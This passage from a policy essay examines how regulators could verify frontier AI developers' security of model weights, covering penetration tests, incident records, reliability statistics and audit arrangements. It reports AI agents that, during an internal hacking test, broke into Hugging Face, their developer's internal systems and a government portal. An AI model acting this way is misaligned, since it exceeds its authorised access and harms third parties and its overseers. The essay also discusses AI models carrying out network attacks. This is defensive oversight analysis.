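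Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders each write a report and replay the attack together. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a plan for repairs. The word "summary" undersells it, since it must include:

- the routes that the testers took and the methods they used
- the flags they captured and those they did not
- any leg-ups and any detections by staff
- the vulnerabilities, how critical they are and what caused them

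The authority has also approved the scope, the intelligence report and the plan of attack. It may ask the bank to leave sensitive information out of the reports, but like the NRC, it can learn a great deal.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test instead of demanding their own. The European Commission requires the attestation to include the dates, the length of the attack, the functions in scope, any that the testers left out, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, and the documents that the authority examined. It does not have to include the result, so it may not show whether the bank lost every flag or none.

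An attestation without a result makes sense for banks, which already have their licences and take the test mainly to learn from it. A second country relies on the first to have supervised the test properly and to see that the bank makes the repairs. Such an attestation would be nearly useless for a frontier developer that needs approval before it trains a model. A licensing body would have to add at least the starting access, the flags and the outcome of the retest. But if the attestation includes a result, the developer can fail, which gives it a reason to argue for an easier test.

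Countries can ask to see more than the attestation. When a bank operates in several EU countries, the lead authority decides which other countries are concerned and tells them about the test. They then have 20 working days to ask to observe it or to assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope document, the summary and the repair plan as well as the attestation. The lead authority can cap the number of participants. An international body could copy this arrangement. One or two states would take part in each test and the others would accept the attestation, which would limit the number of copies of the most dangerous documents.

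The Bank of England runs a similar scheme called CBEST and publishes the weaknesses that recur across tests, without naming the firms. These are usually ordinary flaws, such as unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords and staff who fall for deceptive messages. Since large banks with big security budgets still have these flaws, a reviewer should question the quality of the testing if a report on a frontier developer lists no findings.

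### The tester's ceiling

A test can show only that the defences stopped someone about as capable as the testers. Under the European Commission's rules, an outside team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each. A team of this minimum size working for twelve weeks puts in 36 person-weeks. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes an attacker with 1,000 people, who could put in 52,000 person-weeks a year. Effort is a crude measure of ability, but a gap of more than a thousandfold is hard to dismiss.

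The testers also have to obey the law. They can't blackmail an engineer, place an agent among the job applicants and wait two years, or tamper with chips at the factory. They are also unlikely to use a valuable undisclosed software flaw on a client. Commercial teams will therefore never try several of the attacks on RAND's list, and their failure to break in is very weak evidence about whether a top state service would succeed.

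Leg-ups, which give testers access they have not won themselves, can make a test represent a more capable attacker. If the reviewer thinks that a state could recruit an administrator, the testers can start with an administrator's account. If a state probably has an undisclosed flaw in the remote-access software, the control team can let the testers past it. If the testers still fail, that is much stronger evidence of security than a failure from outside. But it is difficult to decide which footholds a state could obtain, and which of them matter most, without knowing how the developer arranged its defences. Leg-ups also don't make the testers any better at the steps that follow the foothold.

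An intelligence service could also do the testing. It would have the skill, but it might hold back its best methods to avoid revealing them, and the test would then cover weaker attacks than it appeared to. The service would also learn how to steal the weights. A developer might accept this from its own government, but other members of an international body would have less reason to let that service test their systems or to trust its results.

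The ceiling also moves after the test, because attackers' tools keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how well AI models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network without human help. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

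If a developer had tested a similar network in February with the best model then available, and all ten attempts had failed, the formula would have given an upper bound of 26% on the success rate. Two months later, a newer model succeeded in 30% of its attempts. The bound would have been correct for the February model, but attackers could by then have used the newer one. The Institute's network had no defenders watching it, so these results do not mean that an AI model could steal from a frontier developer. They do suggest that a fixed interval between tests, such as the NRC's three years, would be far too long for model weights. A licence could require a new test whenever a new model clearly outperforms those used in the last test.

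### What each document would give a thief

Testers produce some of the most dangerous documents a developer has, and the reviewer can choose how much of them to receive.

| Document | What a reviewer could judge from it | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, such as "the testers did not obtain the dummy weights" | Very little without the scope and starting access | A rough idea of the developer's strength |
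| Summary of scope, rules, starting access, duration, flags and retest | Which attackers the result covers, and how close they came | Where testers did not look, and which layer held them up |
| Full findings report | Whether the attempts really differed, and whether the repairs deal with the causes | Routes that worked, and perhaps still do |

The summary is usually the best choice. It contains nearly everything needed to interpret the verdict, and the reviewer can ask for it after the retest, when the successful attack routes should no longer work. It would still be wise to leave out system names.

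The defenders' report may stay dangerous for longer than the testers' report. Under the European rules, it lists which actions staff detected at each step of the attack. A thief could work out which actions they missed. A developer can patch a server much faster than it can learn to notice a new kind of behaviour.

The findings could also leak from the testing firm. The European Commission requires testers to remove any backdoors they installed and securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained, but the testers will still remember how they got in.

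Anonymous totals like the NRC's would provide less anonymity in frontier AI, because there are so few developers. If one developer delayed its next training run, readers might even be able to tell that it had failed.

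## Incident histories

A penetration test lasts a few weeks, but a developer may have held valuable weights for years. If it has never lost any, that looks like a longer and more realistic test than consultants could arrange. A clean record is also easy to share and reveals very little that would help a thief. Its value as evidence depends on how likely it is that a theft would appear in it.

For a theft to appear in an incident history, someone must attack the developer and get the weights out. Staff must then detect signs of the intrusion and recognise them as a theft, and the developer must report it. The record stays clean if any of these steps doesn't happen, but the developer deserves credit for it only if someone attacked and the defences held.

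Attackers may stay away because they are waiting for a better model. Staff may miss a theft because the original file is still in place and the thief has deleted the logs. They may also misread the signs, for example by mistaking a large transfer at night for a backup, or by cleaning an infected laptop without checking what its user could access. Finally, the developer may keep a known theft secret, which the law doesn't always forbid. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury.

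As an invented example, suppose that thieves have taken the weights of 20 out of 100 developers. If developers detect and report 30% of thefts, six of the 20 will report one. That leaves 94 clean records, 14 of which belong to developers that have lost their weights, so a clean record lowers the probability of theft from 20% to about 15%. If developers detect and report 90% of thefts, only two of the 82 clean records are wrong, and the probability falls to about 2%. In general:

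probability of theft after a clean record = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Here *p* is the probability before seeing the record, and *d* is the share of thefts that developers detect and report. *d* is the product of the success rates at several steps. If staff notice signs of 50% of thefts and recognise 80% of those as thefts, and the developer reports 75% of those recognised, *d* is 30%. For *d* to reach 90%, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

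The reviewer can get some idea of *d* from simulated thefts, so a clean record should come with the results of detection tests.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best current figures on detection come from companies that investigate break-ins. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, measures "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders continued access, lasted 393 days on average.

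Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. Attackers mostly do this to demand a ransom. A state that wanted to use stolen weights quietly would have no reason to reveal the theft, so a developer would have to rely on its own staff or a tip from outside.

These figures probably make detection look better than it is, because Mandiant can measure only intrusions that somebody eventually found. A frontier developer may monitor its systems more closely than the average victim, but it also attracts attackers who are better at hiding.

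Long dwell times make a clean record least reliable for recent months. If a developer detected spies no faster than the typical victim, a history that closed on 31 December would miss at least half of the espionage intrusions that began in September or later. The reviewer should therefore ask about the same period again a year later.

Investigators may also lack the evidence to reconstruct an old intrusion. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that organisations that keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot tell how an intruder who entered earlier got in, or everything the intruder did. If the intruder entered 393 days ago, 90 days of logs cover less than a quarter of the intrusion. A developer could then truthfully report that it had found no evidence of theft, so the reviewer should ask how far back the logs went.

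Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, neither of them a theft of weights, show how delay can keep an event out of the public record. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during what ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes as an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. DW reported that the company suspected a frontier developer. Five days after the disclosure, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

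OpenAI had some earlier evidence of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes credentials.

The other delay was longer. OpenAI reportedly learned in August that its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June, and it told the government in September. If a reviewer had asked OpenAI for its incident history on 31 July, even an honest answer would have left this incident out.

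### Known leaks and thefts at AI developers

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta had given the model to approved researchers, and about a week after the launch someone posted the files on an internet forum. A similar leak happened at Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model.

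In both cases the developer had shared the file, and the leak became known because the leaker published it. Both cases are therefore weak evidence of how well a developer can keep intruders away from weights it has never shared. They show that a reviewer should ask about incidents at customers and partners as well as at the developer.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Nobody outside the company had known about the intrusion until then. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The staff had detected the intrusion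 and understood what it was, so the failure was in the reporting step, at least from an outsider's point of view.

Google was slow to detect an insider's theft of trade secrets about the chips and software in its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted the insider, a former engineer named Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Google has one of the world's strongest security teams, but it found the uploads only about 19 months later, after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in China as the head of a start-up.

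No theft of a frontier developer's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been made public. In a lesser incident, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 2026. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* reports that a journalist discovered this before Anthropic did. The outsiders could use the model, but nothing suggests that they copied its weights. Mandiant also mentions "distillation attacks", in which the weights never leave the developer.

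The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights. In the publicly known leaks of weights, the leaker wanted everyone to have the file. If an intelligence agency had copied a model in 2025, the public record could look the same as it does now.

### A year without a serious attack

A reviewer who is licensing future training runs mainly needs to know whether a serious attack would fail. Even certainty that nobody had stolen the weights would not establish that. A year without a serious attempt provides no evidence either way, because developers with good and bad security are equally likely to avoid theft in such a year.

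The table shows this with invented figures. A serious attack fails 95% of the time against developers with adequate security and 50% of the time against the others. There is at most one such attack a year.

| Circumstances | Adequate developers with a clean year | Inadequate developers with a clean year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack is certain, and developers report every theft | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
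| The chance of an attack is 10%, and developers report every theft | 99.5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| The chance of an attack is 10%, and developers report 30% of thefts | 99.85% | 98.5% | 1.01 |

The last ratio would move a reviewer from 50% to about 50.3%. Ten years of such evidence would move them only to about 53%, even if each year were independent.

### Littlewood and Strigini on perfect records

Engineers faced a related problem with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how confident anyone could be in such software after watching it run without failure. One requirement they considered was that a civil airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours.

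They assume that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor starts with no idea what the rate is. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that the system will last for a further time *t* is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. So a system that has worked perfectly for a year has only even odds of working perfectly for another. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

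Applied to weight security, the formula gives a developer that has gone one year without a theft a 25% chance of getting through a three-year licence without one. The developer would need 57 theft-free years for a 95% chance.

An assessor who starts out confident in the security can reach a more favourable answer. In the simplest version of the model, prior confidence works like extra years of clean record. To reach 95% confidence after watching for one year, the assessor would have to start out as confident as 56 clean years would make them. Nearly all the confidence would come from something other than the record, and the assessor would need good reasons for it. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software that needs to last a million hours but is tested for a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the software will last that long.

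A developer might point out that it has protected several earlier models. For this kind of argument, Littlewood and Strigini assume that each project has the same unknown chance of success and that the assessor again starts in ignorance. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability of success next time is then (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Four well-protected models would give an 83% chance that the fifth will be well protected too. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter. The next AI model almost certainly would, since a more capable model is worth more to a thief.

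Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it. They reject the reading, which people have sometimes made, that the 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit, but they still think some requirements lie far beyond what can be demonstrated. A clean record can therefore contribute to a modest claim about criminals and still be almost useless for a claim about top-priority state operations.

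### Starting from only a few beliefs

One objection to the calculation is that no reviewer is completely ignorant. Ordinary Bayesian methods can use what a reviewer knows, but they need a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody could justify such detailed beliefs about a developer's security. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the record.

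Self-driving cars are an example. To show with 95% confidence that a type of car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a traditional calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver would need 69 million such miles.

The same reasoning works for a developer. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the defences would never fail against criminal groups, and has no view about how weak they are otherwise. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the chance of three further years without a theft is 50% before the reviewer has seen any record, 70% after one year without a theft, and 88% after five. The formula for a reviewer with no prior belief would give only 25% after one year and 63% after five. The higher figures are justified only if the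 reviewer has grounds for the initial 50%, which would have to come from audits, tests or a reading of the architecture.

Any remaining doubt also has a large effect. Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million, and otherwise thinks it is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

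Several other results from this research bear on how to read an incident history:

- *Quiet periods may not be independent.* Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If no spy agency targeted a developer in March, probably none did in April, so two quiet months may be little better than one.
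- *An old record counts for less after a change.* In the numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 trouble-free driving scenarios in the old conditions were worth about 120 in the new ones. A developer that moves its weights to a new cluster should expect a similar sort of discount, though nobody knows how large it should be.
- *A repair should not wipe the record clean.* After a failure, it may seem strict to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points to an earlier proof that it is stricter to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing.

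Bishop and colleagues also show how the operator of a car fleet can start small and expand as it gains safe experience. A licensing body could copy this by granting short licences for less capable models first. But more capable models attract better thieves, so the early record would come from weaker opponents than later models would face. This problem doesn't arise with cars, which do not become more attractive to crash as the fleet grows.

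### Counting effort instead of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether methods similar to those used for software failures could measure security. They concluded that time is usually the wrong thing to count. Software can fail whenever people use it, but a system can go indefinitely without an intentional breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed counting attackers' effort instead, including money, time and skill. This also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as a bribe, where the chance of success depends on how much the attacker offers.

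On this view, a developer's record is measured by how much effort attackers have put into stealing its weights. Suppose attackers spent 20 person-weeks on a developer last year and failed. The state operation that Thiergart and colleagues imagine could spend 52,000 person-weeks in a year. If the formula for complete ignorance applied to effort as well as time, the developer's chance of withstanding that operation would be 20 ÷ 52,020, or about 0.04%. The record is therefore far too short to support a claim that the developer could withstand such an operation. It doesn't show that the developer is weak, because the low figure comes almost entirely from the assumption of ignorance.

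Littlewood and colleagues leave open whether the formula carries over, because attackers differ from accidents in other ways. Attackers can learn from failure. A thief who has tried half of the possible passwords has made progress even though every attempt has failed, and can sell what they have learned. Attackers can also invent an attack that neither they nor the developer had thought of at the start. A long record of failed attacks may therefore be weaker evidence of future security than a similar record of surviving accidents, since the failures may have taught the attackers how to succeed.

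The developer may also miss some breaches, so it can overestimate its own security. Littlewood and colleagues call their proposals tentative and suggest beginning with systems that need only modest security, because those suffer enough breaches to study. This starting point excludes the highest RAND levels. Nobody appears to have measured attackers' effort well enough for a licensing decision.

### Why near misses can be better evidence

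A near miss, meaning an attack that got part of the way to the weights, gives the reviewer some of the information that a record without incidents lacks. It proves that somebody attacked, and it shows how far they got, which defence stopped them, and how long staff took to notice.

One hypothetical developer reports no incidents in three years, while another reports twelve intrusions, none of which reached the weights, and says that staff caught the typical intruder within three hours. If the second developer also caps outbound data at 10 megabits per second, an intruder who started copying a 2-terabyte file immediately would have got less than 1% of it in three hours. The second developer has provided evidence that its defences work against real attackers. The first may have better defences, or it may not be monitoring for intrusions.

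An empty incident record can count against a developer. Suppose that 80% of developers with good monitoring report at least one serious near miss a year, because they are obvious targets and look hard for attacks, while only 20% of those with poor monitoring do. If the initial probability that a developer has good monitoring is 50%, an empty record for the year would lower it to 20%.

Safety researchers would call near misses leading indicators, because they may warn of accidents that have not happened yet. Bishop and colleagues note that the major difficulty is working out how such indicators relate to actual safety. There is no data on this relationship for weight theft. The number of near misses is especially hard to interpret, because it rises both when attacks increase and when staff get better at noticing them. A developer could also inflate it by counting every deceptive email that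 its filters blocked.

The reviewer should define a near miss narrowly, for example as any case in which an unauthorised person obtained a password or a foothold that could lead to the weights. For each near miss, the developer should report when the intrusion began, who noticed it and when, how far it got, and when the developer fixed the weakness. If outsiders raised the alarm in most cases, the developer's own monitoring is probably poor.

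### How punishment empties the record

A developer has little reason to report a near miss if the report delays its licence. Suppose reporting causes a one-month delay, while hiding the incident causes a three-month delay if it is discovered, which has a 10% chance of happening. The expected delay from hiding it is then 0.3 months, which is shorter than the delay from reporting it. The reviewer could reverse this by raising the penalty for concealment above ten months or by removing the penalty for reporting.

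Punishing developers for reporting thefts also makes a clean record much weaker evidence that no theft occurred. If fear of losing a licence cut the share of recognised thefts that developers report from 75% to 10%, *d* would fall from 30% to 4%. A clean record would then lower the probability of theft only from 20% to about 19%. The reviewer would see fewer incidents and might conclude that security had improved.

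Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by limiting punishment for people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can report mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

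A licensing body could offer similar protection to developers that report near misses promptly, though it could not promise anonymity because there are so few developers. The protection should not cover leaving a known weakness unrepaired, and it could not oblige the reviewer to approve a developer whose weights were plainly unsafe. This limits how candid developers will be, because they have most reason to hide a near miss that is serious enough to change the reviewer's decision.

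The reviewer therefore needs a way to check whether the developer reports its incidents. An assessor could compare the reported incidents with the developer's internal logs. Covert exercises could test reporting as well as detection. If testers steal the dummy weights, staff who don't know about the exercise should treat the theft as real, and a report should reach the reviewer within the required time. If staff noticed the theft but nobody sent a report, a clean record from that developer is very weak evidence that its weights are secure.

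### What an incident report would give a thief

The dates and outcomes of past incidents reveal relatively little to a thief, although a long detection time could help one plan. The cause of an incident is more sensitive. If a developer disclosed that an intruder got in through a contractor's account, other thieves would know to look at contractors, and they might succeed even after the developer had closed that account. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) quotes two investigators of a hospital computer failure who described accidents as signals of vulnerabilities deep within a system, and a thief can use those signals as easily as a reviewer can.

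Unrepaired weaknesses are the most dangerous part of an incident report, and the list of repairs can be long. In the OpenAI break-in, an intruder read 956 stored secrets. After a theft like that, the developer has to work out which secrets still grant access and replace them. Until it finishes, a list of those not yet replaced would show a thief which stolen credentials still worked.

The reviewer can avoid holding most of this. The developer could send a short notice at once, with the dates, how far the intruder got and whether the weights are still at risk. An assessor could examine the cause and the repairs on the developer's premises, then tell the reviewer whether the same weakness exists elsewhere. The reviewer would need to know that a serious weakness remains open, and for how long, but not where it is. Even this would interest a thief, so the reviewer should keep the notice confidential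 at least until the repair is complete. American regulators stopped publishing grid companies' violations for much the same reasons.

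## Having someone other than the reviewer read the architecture

Certificates, measurements, tests and incident records cover only existing defences and attack routes that somebody has already examined. A reviewer who relies on them alone won't learn how the defences fit together, but someone else can learn this by reading the architecture.

### What the design reveals and outcomes don't

Suppose there are 40 ways to reach a developer's weights and testers have time to try 15. Neither the testers nor the reviewer would learn anything about the other 25. A reader with the network diagram could list every route it shows and ask what blocks each one.

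Reading the architecture is also the most reliable way to find a weakness that several defences share. Suppose a developer has the four layers of security that RAND recommends at SL4, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the layers are independent, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of getting through all four. But if one administrator's account can switch off every layer, and the attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over, the chance of theft is just over 5%, about 500 times as high. A reader could find this problem in the access lists. Separate tests of the layers would show a 10% chance of getting through each in both cases, and a full exercise would reveal the problem only if the testers happened to capture that account.

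Errors of scope are another reason to read the design. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, a developer may protect its public product with good authentication, rate limits and monitoring but leave its weight storage and training systems less well protected. An auditor who examines only the product will miss this, and one who examines only the best-known model may miss a custom version in a data centre that a customer controls.

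Finally, a developer may plan to train its next model on a cluster it hasn't built yet. Nobody has attacked that cluster, audited it or timed its alarms, so the design is the only direct evidence about it.

### Four levels of assurance

An outsider can find out more from a deeper audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect |
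|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal documents, key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safety measures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | At least months; security documents, past incidents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice where they looked; basic security failures | Problems where they did not look; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
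| AAL-3 | Several years; any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

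Unlike RAND's security levels, which describe how strong the defences are, these levels describe how sure the auditor can be. An auditor could therefore reach AAL-3 and be highly confident that the weights are badly protected.

Auditors directly verify all the important parts of a developer's information security only at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving them. These are strong assumptions to make about a company that needs a licence. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on even an AAL-3 result when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. An international body would therefore want AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

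The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These are small sums compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so a shortage of methods and qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money.

The levels are based on judgement. Nobody has measured how often auditors at each level miss a serious weakness. Several co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI developers and would benefit from deeper access.

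### The case for withholding the file

Every additional reader of the security architecture makes a leak more likely. Membership in an international body also poses a more direct risk, because the few states able to mount the most advanced operations on RAND's scale are the ones the body would most want as members. If every member may read the architecture, the body gives it to the states most capable of stealing the weights.

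The file also stops being useful to the reviewer sooner than to a thief. Suppose it contains 200 facts about the defences, and each has a 0.5% chance per month of becoming false. After six months, the chance that the whole file is still correct is about 0.2%, so a reviewer could no longer rely on it as a complete account. But about 194 of the facts would still be true, and a thief may need only a few of them.

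An architecture file describes what the developer intended to build. It may include a rule that two people must approve every request for the weights, which would reassure a reader even if the second person approves everything in practice. Readers also disagree, as RAND's experts did about the highest security levels, so a reader's verdict on those levels is partly opinion.

The danger from rival states is a good reason not to circulate the file, but one trusted person could still read it on the developer's premises. Because of the other problems, this person should probably return often, inspect machines as well as documents, and talk to the staff who operate the machines. It is harder to decide who this person should be.

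### Who could read it instead

| Arrangement | Who sees the architecture | What the reviewer receives | Whom the reviewer must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared national assessor | Security-cleared officials from the developer's country | A signed finding | That country's government | The government favours its own developer |
| Jointly chosen assessor | An expert acceptable to both sides | Answers to agreed questions | The expert | Nobody acceptable is competent, or a thief targets the expert |
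| Reading room or evidence store | Visiting readers, who take no copies away | The readers' conclusions | The readers, and the developer to supply a true and complete file | The developer leaves something out |
| Split teams | Several teams, each of which sees one part | Separate findings, which a coordinator combines | Each team and the coordinator | Nobody sees a weakness that spans two parts |
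| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside the developer | Regular reports and warnings | The evaluators, and the developer to give them access | The developer controls what they can see or report |

A cleared national assessor probably adds the least exposure, because the developer's government may already know a lot about its defences. European officials have discussed a similar arrangement across borders. Hungary has called for a team of pre-vetted, security-cleared independent evaluators, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The team could join the development and testing of advanced models and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous one, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

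Foreign governments may not believe a national assessor. EU countries accept each other's supervision of bank tests, but they share laws and courts, which rival AI powers do not. The assessor's government may want its own developer to win, or may be one of that developer's customers. An unfavourable finding would be more convincing than a favourable one, because the government would have had reasons to avoid it. Foreign observers could help by checking the procedure without seeing the file. They could confirm, for instance, that the assessor spent ten days on site and chose which staff to interview.

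The two sides could choose an assessor jointly by each striking unacceptable names from a list, as parties to a commercial dispute sometimes do to select an arbitrator. They would then agree on the questions, such as whether any single account controls more than one layer of security. Twenty yes-or-no answers contain at most 20 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct a network diagram. But a thief could still learn where to start from a single answer that reveals a weakness, so the answers should be confidential.

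Finding someone suitable would be hard. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and they recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in a company they audit. The chosen expert would also become a target for spies, especially if they examined several developers.

A reading room keeps the file under the developer's control. Companies considering a merger use "clean rooms" so that a small team can examine confidential records without passing them to colleagues who might misuse them. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read on site without taking notes. An evidence store is a lasting version of a reading room, where the developer keeps dated designs, logs and test reports for readers to consult later.

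The developer could edit the documents in the store. To guard against this, it could give the reviewer a hash of each document when the document enters the store. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but a reader can later recalculate it to check that the document hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't prove that the document was true to begin with, so readers should also compare a random sample of the documents with the live systems, and count an unexplained refusal to show something against the developer.

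Splitting the work between teams limits what any one person could leak. One team might examine the network, another the access lists and another the buildings. But the teams could then miss weaknesses shared between those parts, which are the kind that make reading the architecture worthwhile. The developer could reduce the problem by giving every administrator's account a code number. Each team would report which numbers its part depends on, and a coordinator who saw the same number on three lists would know to investigate, without learning whose account it was. The method works only for dependencies that somebody thought to number, so it would be safer to let one lead assessor see everything.

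### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. That is certainly true of weight theft. Apollo Research evaluates AI safety and has since agreed to do this work at OpenAI, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

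However, the evaluators may not look at weight security. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on the danger that AI models will covertly subvert their developers. Its method would still suit a licensing body. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report the results. One claim might be that no more than 20 people can request access to a full copy of the weights. An evaluator who spends months in the company could also notice if that number rose to 50.

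Independence is a problem with the first appointments. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

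Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not seek approval of the full text, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

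A licensing body could avoid much of this argument by requiring two reports. The developer could redact the public one to protect its trade secrets, but would have no control over the confidential one sent to the reviewer. If the confidential report did not arrive, the reviewer should assume it was unfavourable.

Some precautions against leaks could weaken the evaluation. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. Staff may be less frank about bad security when a colleague is listening, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of experts. But some precautions are necessary, because each evaluator's account is another one that a thief could take over. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks that outside evaluation creates, including stolen credentials and access that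 continues after an evaluation has ended. Evaluators of weight security need to see who can read the weights, which they can do without read access of their own.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

All these arrangements depend on trusting a person with secrets. Arms-control researchers have tried to replace that person with a machine. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to confirm that a container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. The owner won't let them look inside, and a detailed radiation measurement could also reveal the design.

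An *information barrier* lets a device take the measurement without showing it to anyone. The two sides first agree on what the device should look for, such as weapons-quality plutonium above a certain mass. The device measures the radiation from the container, compares the result with the agreed thresholds, and shows a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. It then erases the data. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

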